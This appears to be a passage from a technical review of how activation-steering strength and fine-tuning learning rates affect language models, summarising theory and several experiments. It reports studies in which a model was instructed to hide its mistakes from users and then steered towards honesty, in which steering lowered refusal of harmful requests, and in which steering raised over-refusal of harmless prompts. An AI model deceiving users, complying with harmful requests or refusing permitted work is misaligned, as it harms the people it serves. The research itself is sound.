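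"Happy" rises from 0.09 to about 0.50 and then falls, even though it belongs to the target concept. Each unit of α multiplies its weight by about 7, but multiplies the weight of "ecstatic" by about 20, so "ecstatic" eventually crowds it out. The slope of the formula gives the general rule:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by the token's current probability. A token's probability rises while its M is above this average. The average keeps rising because its slope equals the variance of M, which is positive, so a token's probability peaks when the average passes its M. In the example, the average reaches 2, the M of "happy", at α ≈ 1.73, where the probability of "happy" peaks at 0.52. The probability of "ecstatic" never peaks because its M is the highest, and the probability of "table" only falls because its M is the lowest.

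Tokens outside the target concept have lower M values, so their probabilities peak at a lower α than those of target tokens. Some peak at a negative α, so they only lose probability as α increases from zero. There can therefore be a range of strengths at which the target tokens are gaining probability and the model still spreads its probability over several tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the "sweet spot". Its location depends on the prompt, which determines the starting probabilities, so a coefficient that suits one prompt can be too large for another.

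A program that always prints the most likely token would print "table" below α ≈ 1.15, "happy" between α ≈ 1.15 and α ≈ 2.20, and "ecstatic" above that.

### The S-curve for the target concept

To follow a whole concept, add up the probabilities of its tokens and call the total F. Its slope is

dF/dα = F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

If the difference in brackets were constant, F would follow the logistic function, the standard S-curve, which grows slowly while the concept is rare, fastest when F is near one half, and slowly again when the concept is almost certain. In practice the difference changes with α, starting at 2.1 and approaching 3 in the example, which distorts the S somewhat. The difference is always positive for the target concept, so F never decreases.

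The result fits earlier work by von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024). In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, they found that the probability of a concept in a steered model's output followed a tanh curve, which is the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the same shape from a different starting point in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat steering as changing the probability a model assigns to a persona, such as a psychopathic one, before it has read any evidence. The persona's log-odds then rise linearly with the steering coefficient, so its probability follows an S-curve. Examples of the persona in the prompt also raise the log-odds, with diminishing returns. A prompt with many examples therefore lowers the steering strength at which the persona starts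 to appear. Near the midpoint of the curve, a small increase in either the coefficient or the number of examples can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

As α grows, the probability of a concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M approaches zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this correctly, but they write in their text that the probability returns to its unsteered value when α is very large. In the example, "Happy" has an M between the other two. Its probability returns to 0.09 at α ≈ 4.5, but keeps falling and is about 0.0004 at α = 10. The error may arise because the probability of such a concept has the same limit for large positive and large negative α. The difference matters in practice because strong steering also removes the concepts the model needs to answer the prompt.

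### The cost near zero

Steering also changes a model's predictions on text that has nothing to do with the target. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the loss rises by approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that the unsteered model might predict, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and the curve is flat there. In the example the variance is 0.41, so the loss rises by about 0.002 nats at α = 0.1 and by about 0.009 at α = 0.2. This rise is the same quantity as the KL divergence between the unsteered and the steered model, with the unsteered model as P.

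The variance can't be zero, because target tokens have a positive M and the others don't. Every dose in the simplified model therefore does some harm, but small doses do little. The target concept gains probability roughly in proportion to α, while the harm grows with α², so halving a small dose roughly halves the benefit and cuts the harm to about a quarter.

Small drops in the probability of each token compound over a long answer. Suppose every token of a 100-token passage had the probabilities in the example. A typical passage from the unsteered model would keep 81% of its original probability at α = 0.1, 40% at 0.2, 11% at 0.3 and 2% at 0.4. Over the same range, the probability of a joyful token would rise only from 10% to 21%.

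Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) had already derived a similar trade-off in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They assumed that steering separates good answers from bad ones along one direction and adds random noise to the scores of unrelated answers. Under those assumptions, the measure of desired behaviour stays on or above a tanh curve, and the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly stays below a curve that at first falls with the square of the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues overlook these bounds when they describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, but their formula goes further by giving the exact probability of every token in the simplified model.

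The claim that any steering raises the loss depends on perfect training. If a real model gives joyful words slightly too little probability in some collection of texts, a small push towards joy lowers its loss on those texts, so the best α for them is a little above zero.

### Very strong steering in a real transformer

In the simplified model, the loss grows without limit. Once "ecstatic" has nearly all the probability, each further unit of α adds about 2.8 nats to the loss. In a transformer, the loss levels off because the model normalises the residual stream before each layer and again before the final matrix.

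Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the stream h at some layer. After the last layer, the stream is

h + αv + R

where R is the sum of everything that the later layers have added. Those layers read only normalised copies of the stream, so their outputs stay within fixed bounds however large α becomes, and so does R. The term αv has no such bound, and at large α it outweighs the other two. The final normalisation then discards its length and keeps its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores converge to values that depend only on v and the model's final weights. The model then makes the same predictions for every prompt. Since a fixed set of predictions has a fixed average loss on any given text, the loss stops rising.

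We can estimate how quickly the prompt's influence fades as steering gets stronger. If we ignore R and assume that v is at right angles to the original stream, then after we scale the steered stream to length one, its components are 1/√(1 + η²) along the original stream and η/√(1 + η²) along v, where η is the relative strength.

| Relative strength η | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
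| Component along the original stream | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Component along the steering vector | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Up to about η = 0.2, the component along v grows almost in proportion to η, and the original stream shrinks very little. Between 0.5 and 2, the component along v becomes larger than the original stream. Beyond 5, raising η further barely increases the component along v.

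In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a curve like this in a Gemma model and a Qwen model. They compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. The log-odds between the two rose in a straight line at small coefficients, then bent and flattened. The simplified theory explains the straight line, and normalisation can explain the bend and the flattening.

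Xu and colleagues instead argue that the curve bends because strong steering pushes activations out of the region that the model learned to handle in training, so the later layers can no longer process them properly. They multiplied the linear formula by a factor that shrinks outside this region, and in most settings the result explained over 95% of the variation. However, the full curve has nine adjustable numbers, so a good fit does little to show which explanation is correct, and both could be true.

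They found the same shapes when they scaled up a weight change instead of a steering vector. The proof of the prompt-independent limit doesn't carry over directly, because a weight change multiplies the layer's input, so what it adds to the residual stream still varies with the prompt.

### Why some target effects fall again

In the simplified theory, the target concept never declines as steering gets stronger, but Wu and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found effects that rose and then fell. A possible reason is that the model's output stops depending on the prompt in the limit of strong steering, and only some target effects require the model to read the prompt.

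Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, and measured how often its answer matched a persona. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with measurements they had held back, but only for steering coefficients between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At larger coefficients, the probability of a matching answer fell back to 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples of the persona.

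The paper attributes the fall in persona-matching answers to a breakdown of the linear relationship between the steering vector and the concept. The prompt-independent limit, where steering is so strong that the answer no longer depends on the statement, gives a more specific explanation. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model in this limit will match the persona exactly half the time.

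Steering can still succeed in this limit if the intended effect is only the use of certain words. If the aim is for the model to mention joy, a model that writes "joyful" forever fully meets it. Whether the measured curve falls after rising therefore depends partly on what the experimenter counts as success.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with nine million parameters, which they trained themselves, to a Qwen 3 model with eight billion. The others are two smaller Qwen 3 models and seven from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The twelve target concepts include joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. A larger Gemma model wrote 500 passages as if it were the concept itself, which served as the positive examples. In the main experiments, the negative examples were 500 passages that the model under test wrote from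 an empty prompt.

They first plotted the eight most likely tokens at α = 200. Most of these rose, peaked and fell as α increased, while a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. The tokens usually suited the concept: "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, "murderous" and "destruction" for evil. For lying, they included "truth". An α of 200 adds 200 times the natural difference between the positive and negative passages, so this selection favours tokens that are most likely at doses far above any useful one.

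The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M become the most likely. In experiments, this held for steering at the last layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where experimenters more often steer. The simplified model has nothing between the steering vector and the final scores, whereas in a transformer every layer after the steered one can change the vector's effect.

To measure concept probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 texts per point. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters judged whether each text expressed the concept. They told it to answer yes if any related word appeared, even in text that made no sense. This rule suits the theory, which is about the probability of concept words, but the top of an S-curve can therefore consist of degenerate output.

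Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped, but there were enough exceptions that Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction only "partially verified" across their wider set of experiments. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 gave less consistent results than the other models, and the concept of lying gave less regular results than the concept of joy. At intermediate strengths, punctuation marks sometimes became the most likely tokens, and the output degenerated into strings of them.

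The judge caused one exception. When the researchers steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came largely from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Stricter instructions, with examples of what not to count, removed most of this rise. The correction is reasonable, but the researchers made it after seeing that the curve didn't fit, so the corrected curve is weaker evidence than one scored by a rule fixed in advance.

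The loss followed the theory most closely. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss curve was U-shaped around α = 0 and reached a plateau at large positive and negative values. The plateau shows that the quadratic growth in loss von Rütte and colleagues had reported earlier holds only near α = 0. In a separate test, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell as steering towards evil became stronger.

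### How steep the change can be

Everything in the simplified model changes continuously with α, but the changes can be very steep. When two tokens compete, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of e^(αd), where d is the difference between their M values. If one token starts with 10% of their combined probability, it reaches 90% after α has increased by 4.4/d. For "ecstatic" and "happy", d is 1, so α must increase by 4.4. If d were 20, α would need to increase by 0.22.

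M is also hard to use for predicting where a collapse will occur in a real model. Apart from the failure at intermediate layers, concepts such as lying have no fixed list of words, and real prompts mix several concepts. The simplified model has no individual neurons, so it can't describe a collapse that starts in a single neuron.

The theory is also limited to one prediction from a fixed context, while a real model adds each token it writes to the context for the next. When a model is steered towards joy, the joyful words it writes become examples in its context, and by the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, such examples add to the effect of steering. A coefficient that is safe for the first sentence may therefore be too strong a few paragraphs later.

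## What steering experiments find as strength increases

The theory predicts that a target effect follows an S-curve and that very strong steering makes a model's output stop depending on its prompt. Experiments show both, but the measured curves vary widely. Some effects stay high after the text becomes incoherent, others peak and then reverse, and some barely change at any usable strength. The shape depends on the behaviour, the steering vector and what the experimenters count as success.

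### Effects that outlast the text

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Bodin and colleagues made two eight-billion-parameter models, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, either more or less likely to refuse requests. They built each vector from one dataset in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for answered requests from the average for refused requests. They scaled the vector to a standard length and added it at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. A separate language model judged the answers.

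One test used 100 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tülu 3 refused 16% of them without steering. The table shows the model's results when steered with vectors from two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and Do-Not-Answer, and with a random vector.

| Dose | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix: refusals | 56% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| WildGuardMix: degenerate answers | 0% | 0% | 33% | 98% |
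| Do-Not-Answer: refusals | 41% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Do-Not-Answer: degenerate answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Random vector: refusals | 16% | 20% | 24% | 23% |
| Random vector: degenerate answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Refusals and degenerate answers can both approach 100% because Bodin and colleagues scored them separately. An answer that opens with an apology and then repeats it indefinitely would presumably count as both. The paper rejects any dose at which more than 10% of answers are degenerate. By that rule, the WildGuardMix vector becomes unusable somewhere between 4 and 6, while the Do-Not-Answer vector is still usable at 8.

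The choice of examples affects the collapse more than the target effect. Bodin and colleagues also built ten vectors from random subsets of the same data, each with 128 refusals and 128 ordinary answers. At a dose of 4, all ten produced between 94% and 98% refusals. At a dose of 6, the share of degenerate answers ranged from 7% to 43%, so a limit measured for one of these vectors may not hold for another.

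The onset also depends on the prompts. With the WildGuardMix vector, the median dose needed for a coherent refusal was 1 on a second set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, 3 on the set in the table, and 4 on everyday requests that don't sound harmful. This fits the theory, in which a prompt already close to the target behaviour needs a smaller dose.

Adding the vector produced a plateau, but subtracting it, which makes the model refuse less, produced a reversal. The share of harmful requests that Tülu 3 complied with rose up to a dose of 8, then fell by more than half by a dose of 12, where every answer was degenerate. An answer counted as compliance only if it addressed the request, which degenerate text rarely does.

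Sentiment scores can also keep rising as quality falls, because a string of cheerful words can still score as positive. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used coefficients from −5 to 5 at middle-to-late layers. In Llama 8B, the summaries became more positive with every increase up to 5, but above 1.5 they matched the reference summaries less and less.

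### Effects that peak and reverse

In the same experiments, steering towards a topic became more effective as the coefficient rose to 2, but was less effective at 5, as the text degraded. If Braun and colleagues had stopped at 2, the topic curve would have looked like the sentiment curve. An effect that only increases over the tested range may therefore weaken at higher strengths. They tested no coefficients between 2 and 5, so the peak could be anywhere in that interval.

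Reversal seems to be the most common pattern when the behaviour requires meaningful text. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores typically peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Formatting such as double spaces can persist even when the text is incoherent.

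Some behaviours responded to steering better than others, but the paper's two rankings of them conflict. In the coefficient sweep, formatting and stock characters such as pirates reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and harmful tendencies such as deception peaked lower and declined sooner. In a comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering, harmful tendencies 71.3 and stock characters 67.1. Public figures such as Marie Curie came last in both rankings. In the comparison, they averaged 51.4 under steering, while prompting the model to be the person scored 89.1.

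Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but they steered only one layer, and another layer might have worked better for public figures.

They also found that vectors built from more examples worked at larger coefficients. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets peaked at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose and broke the text only at higher values. They attribute this to less noise in the vector. However, the raw difference between the positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, so each unit of the coefficient probably added a shorter vector. The vectors from larger datasets may therefore have worked at higher coefficients partly because the dose was smaller. Comparing vectors at equal relative strength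 would separate the two explanations.

### Behaviours that barely respond

Toxicity was the hardest property to change in the summarisation experiments. In Llama 1B, the average toxicity score was zero at a coefficient of 1 and 0.10 at a coefficient of 2, while the sentiment score rose from 0.20 to 0.79 over the same range. In Llama 8B, text quality began to fall sharply above a coefficient of 1, before the summaries became noticeably toxic. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason toxicity was hard to change.

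A model that resists steering alone may still produce the behaviour when the prompt also asks for it. Braun and colleagues found that a Llama model with three billion parameters produced toxic text at moderate coefficients when they also requested it in the prompt. Combining prompting and steering made other behaviours easier to produce as well. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, a coefficient of 0.5 plus a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as a coefficient of 1.5 alone. This agrees with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which prompting and steering add to the same log-odds. But the combination can also start to damage the output at a lower coefficient. In a Qwen model steered towards a topic, it lowered summary quality more than steering alone did, especially at coefficients above 1.

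A weak response can also come from a poor vector. Bodin and colleagues built one from 393 pairs of answers that a dataset's creators wrote themselves, using activations at the token for an answer's letter. At a dose of 8, Tülu 3 refused 35% of the harmless prompts in the table's test, and 30% of its answers were degenerate. Across all their tests, in both directions, 54% of the prompts produced degenerate text without first showing the target effect, compared with 15% for a random vector and 1% for the WildGuardMix vector. An experimenter with only the first vector might wrongly conclude that refusal is hard to steer.

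The size of the raw difference is a poor predictor of a vector's quality. Across the 50 behaviours in Bas and Novak, it had almost no correlation with the resulting trait score (r = −0.045). The data used to build a vector also doesn't have to come from the model's own training. WildGuardMix was part of Tülu 3's training data, but the vector built from it was also the best one for Llama 3.1, which isn't known to have trained on that dataset.

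### Which abilities fail first

Steering can make a model less accurate on an exam even when its writing remains coherent. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, told Llama 3.3 70B to hide its own mistakes from users, then steered it towards honesty. They tried every layer and coefficients from 1 to 5, where 1 adds the average difference between honest and dishonest answers along the vector. With a coefficient of 4 at layer 26, a judge's honesty score rose from 24 to 75 out of 100, and coherence fell only from 94 to 89. The same setting lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by about 13 percentage points, from 82.2% without steering.

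Coherence fell more sharply in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that finds features linked to a requested behaviour and changes their activation. They tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions and asked the models to write out their reasoning. They used only the tool's default strength, so each result is a single point on a dose-response curve.

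| | Llama 8B, unsteered | Llama 8B, steered | Llama 70B, unsteered | Llama 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, out of 5 | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| MMLU accuracy | 64% | 46% | 86% | 73% |

Coherence and accuracy were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 in each model. Even the least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model never marked its final choice, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge. The drop also depended on which behaviour was steered. Llama 8B scored 61% when steered to be concise, 32% when steered to be humorous and 25% when steered to be educational.

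Steered text can become factually inaccurate while remaining fluent. In Braun and colleagues' summarization experiments, strong steering first led models to invent details that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. The models repeated words associated with the target only at higher strengths. Comparing the summaries with the article would catch the invented details, which a check for repetition would miss.

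Behaviours close to the target can also change before there is any general damage. A developer might add the WildGuardMix vector to make Tülu 3 refuse harmful requests more reliably. On the second set of suspicious-sounding prompts, a dose of 2 raised refusals of harmless requests from 46% to 96% but produced no degenerate answers, so a coherence test would not detect that the model had become far less useful. Side effects between two behaviours can also occur in only one direction. Steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering its sentiment barely affected toxicity.

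### Differences between models

A steering strength that one model tolerates can ruin another's output, even when strength is measured relative to the norm of the residual stream. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to three billion parameters towards emotions such as calm and hostility. At every layer, he added a steering vector scaled to a fraction of the residual stream's norm. The table gives the perplexity of the output from five of the models, as scored by a separate language model.

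| Model | Strength 0.005 | Strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 78.8 | 958.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 1,869.8 |

Jeong sorts the models into three groups: GPT-2 and Gemma 2 stayed coherent, Gemma 3 repeated itself, and Qwen and Llama became incoherent. From strength 0.03, the Qwen models also inserted Chinese words that suited the emotion. Perplexity alone doesn't support the three groups, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores low. Gemma 2, which Jeong counts as coherent, has the lowest perplexity in the table, and reading its outputs would show whether they are coherent.

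The pushes accumulate across layers, so his strengths are larger in effect than they look. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a strength of 0.02 at each could add up to a relative strength of roughly 0.24 by the end. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so it receives more than twice as many pushes. This may explain some of the difference between these two models, but Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and its perplexity did not explode.

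For each model, Jeong distinguishes the strengths at which the behaviour flips, steering works best and the text collapses. GPT-2's tone flipped from aggressive to calm between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02. A separate emotion classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. The model always chose the most likely token, so the sudden flip in its text doesn't show an equally sudden change inside it. Jeong recommends starting at a strength of 0.005 in all the models.

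Steering generally degrades larger models less. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful at coefficients that badly damaged smaller ones. Llama 70B also degraded less than Llama 8B in experiments by Sprejer and colleagues, but the default setting may have been a weaker dose for the larger model. Model family can matter more than size. Llama 3.2 3B was the largest model that Jeong steered, and its output had the highest perplexity.

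The best layer also differs between models. Herbster and colleagues got their best results about a third of the way through Llama 3.3 70B, at layers 26 and 29 of 80, and halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, at layer 32 of 64.

### How long the steering lasts

A coefficient sets the size of the push at one token, but most methods repeat that push at every token, so the dose also depends on how many tokens are steered. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama's response but not the prompt, honesty reached 38 instead of 75 at the same layer and coefficient. Coherence was slightly better, at 91 instead of 89. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to lie before the model begins its answer.

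Damage can also build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues told Llama to be dismissive, steered it towards compassion, and ran ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. Coherence declined over the conversation even though the steering coefficient was the same at every token. The share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18%. The coefficient had looked acceptable in single answers, so a limit based on single answers can be too high for a long conversation.

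Steering only a few tokens can be enough, however. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) start steering at the last token of the prompt and stop after a short span, sometimes after that single token. The effect can persist because later tokens attend to the altered one, and because the model's first words influence the rest of its answer. Across four models and five tasks, this brief steering often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, while preserving more of the models' general ability. It also influenced the format of final answers that came after reasoning.

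Zhu and Zhu also identify conditions under which a stronger push at one token affects attention about as much as a weaker push at several. Strength and the number of tokens pushed can therefore partly substitute for each other, so a coefficient means little unless the experimenter also reports which tokens received it.

### Whether gentler methods move the collapse

Other methods limit side effects by steering only the tokens that seem to need it. Herbster and colleagues measured how far each token's activation lay along the honesty or compassion direction and left it unchanged if it was already past a boundary. The "target" method moves the remaining activations to a fixed point on the desired side. The "mirror" method reflects them across the boundary, so activations further on the wrong side move further. The table compares both methods with uniform steering in Llama 3.3 70B, each at its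 chosen setting.

| Aim and method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, no steering | 24 | 94 | 82% |
| Honesty, uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty, target | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Honesty, mirror | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion, no steering | 25 | 88 | 82% |
| Compassion, uniform | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion, target | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Compassion, mirror | 71 | 95 | 82% |

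(The trait and coherence scores without steering come from the model with the harmful instruction, and its MMLU accuracy from the ordinary unsteered model.)

The mirror method did the least damage but also had the weakest effect in both cases. A smaller uniform push might have had a similar result. The target method did worst on MMLU when the aim was honesty because it unnecessarily steered many neutral tokens in exam questions that fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. In Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering for honesty reached 80 with a coherence of 93, while the target and mirror methods reached 66 and 54 with similar coherence.

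As the coefficient rose, uniform steering eventually damaged the text severely, while the selective methods kept it coherent over a wider range of settings. Herbster and colleagues present this as a practical advantage because the exact setting matters less. However, they also measured the change to the activations, which grew steadily under uniform steering but stayed roughly level under the selective methods. Raising the coefficient in a selective method therefore adds little to the dose. The collapse moves to a higher coefficient, or out of the tested range, but these results don't show that the text would stay coherent under a larger change to the activations.

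Braun and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a simpler rule, which does not steer any token whose activation already lies further towards the target than that of the average positive example. In a Gemma model with four billion parameters, the rule reduced the damage to the summaries but also weakened control over them.

Prefix steering has better evidence for a real improvement, because Zhu and Zhu compared methods at similar levels of control and often found that it caused less capability loss. That improvement is within the usable range of strengths. To show that any of these methods shifts the point of collapse, an experimenter would need to plot the damage against the measured change in activations and keep increasing the strength until every method fails.

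## Learning rate and length of training in fine-tuning

An experimenter sets the size of a steering intervention directly, but in fine-tuning sets a learning rate and a number of steps, and the size of the resulting change also depends on the gradients along the way. In one idealised case, simple algebra gives an exact upper limit on the learning rate. Real models can lose much of their ability at rates where training still runs smoothly, so the limit predicts capability loss poorly, but it helps explain why high rates do so much damage.

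### The rate at which training diverges

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and equals ½λw², a parabola with its minimum at w = 0. The number λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

In this section, η is the learning rate, not the relative strength of a steering vector. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. Above 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training diverges.

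With λ = 50, the limit is η = 0.04. At η = 0.039, each step multiplies the error by −0.95, and 0.6% of the initial error remains after 100 steps. At η = 0.041, each step multiplies it by −1.05, and after 100 steps the error is about 130 times its initial size. After ten steps, the same two rates leave 60% and 163% of the initial error. For any fixed number of steps, the final error is a smooth function of the learning rate, and the curve near 0.04 gets steeper as the number of steps increases.

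A neural network's loss is more curved in some directions in weight space than in others. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. It sets the limit on the learning rate because, as the rate increases, the error in the sharpest direction is the first to grow.

The loss of a real network isn't a parabola, so its sharpness changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then oscillates around that value, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001. An experimenter therefore can't measure the sharpness once and choose a rate just below the limit, because the sharpness tends to rise towards 2/η for whichever rate is chosen.

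*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) gives three reasons why this result may apply only partly to language models. Language models train on small random batches, usually on each text only once, and with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, which shortens steps in steep directions. The stability limit therefore applies to the rescaled curvature rather than to sharpness.

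### Forgetting without divergence

Learning rates from here on are given in millionths, so a rate of 10 means 0.00001. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tasks (answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool for a request, and answering questions from the American bar exam). They tried rates of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 with three batch sizes (the number of examples behind each step), and made two passes through the data in every run. After each run they tested nine abilities the model already had, including coding, mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

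The table compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer and learns to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, which also sees the example answer. For each task and method, the table shows the run with the highest score, calculated as the gain on the new task minus the average loss of older abilities, in percentage points.

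| Task and method | Rate | New-task gain | Loss of older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, supervised | 30 | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 30 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use, supervised | 20 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 30 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam, supervised | 50 | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | 40 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Joshi and colleagues call a loss of more than 2 points mild forgetting and a loss of more than 12 points catastrophic. Under supervised fine-tuning, the chemistry model had still lost less than 2 points at a rate of 30, the tool-use model had lost more than 2 by a rate of 20, and the bar-exam model was approaching a 12-point loss at a rate of 50. At a rate of 100, every combination of task and method had lost roughly 12 to 31 points on average. The sweep included no rates between 50 and 100, so it can't show how abrupt the fall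 is in that range.

This is hard to detect from the new-task score, which levels off while forgetting continues. Choosing the chemistry run by its new-task score alone would have raised that score by another 2.2 points and lowered the score on older abilities by another 7.1 points.

Two tool-use runs show the difference most clearly. The first used a learning rate of 10 with batches of 16 and scored 66.3% on the new task, while the second used a learning rate of 50 with batches of 64 and scored 67.4%. The test has only 97 questions, so the gap of 1.03 points is one question. But on six older tests, the second run's average was 9.27 points lower than the first's. Its score for following instructions fell from 73% to 40%, while the first run's fell only to 70%.

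The runs differ in batch size as well as learning rate, and smaller batches mean more steps for the same data. The gentler run took four times as many steps at a fifth of the rate. The product of rate and steps is therefore only 25% higher for the damaging run, so using it to measure the strength of fine-tuning would hide most of the difference between the runs.

Scores fell most on tests in which the model writes its answer. At a rate of 100, they fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Similarly, at a rate of 50, the bar-exam model in the table dropped from 72% to 53% on mathematics but stayed at 72% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Removing half of a model's weights produced a similar gap between the two formats. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to separate lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

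Self-distillation had a wider range of learning rates between the two markers than supervised fine-tuning on all three tasks, and did less damage beyond the second marker. Its curve therefore slopes more gently, but forgetting doesn't necessarily start later. On chemistry, self-distillation had lost 3.2 points at the learning rate where supervised fine-tuning had lost 1.4.

Joshi and colleagues also repeated some of the settings from *Retaining by Doing*, which had reported that supervised fine-tuning forgets much more than reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning on MMLU questions at a rate of 50, Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other tests. At a rate of 10, with smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and its other scores rose slightly. With reinforcement learning, it gained 12.0 points and lost 1.2. In this case, most of the apparent difference between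 the methods came from comparing them at a single, poorly chosen rate.

### When a low rate costs too much

A low learning rate doesn't always preserve most of the gain. In the bar-exam task, supervised runs that lost no more than 3 points on older abilities gained at most 7.3 points, less than a third of the gain in the table. Self-distillation gained up to 18.5 points under the same limit.

General performance can also drop sharply when a model has to learn entirely new facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score on questions about these invented authors from 53.5% to 83.5%, while lowering its average on four general tests by 9.6 points. A small fixed learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but the model reached only 65.8% on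 the new facts.

Their alternative is to vary the rate during the run. They prove that, for small learning rates, one step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most about

C · η · √L

where L is the loss on the current batch and C is a constant. The step is η times the gradient, and the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. That gap is at most proportional to √L. The bound is therefore highest when the model is doing badly on the new data, which is usually at the start.

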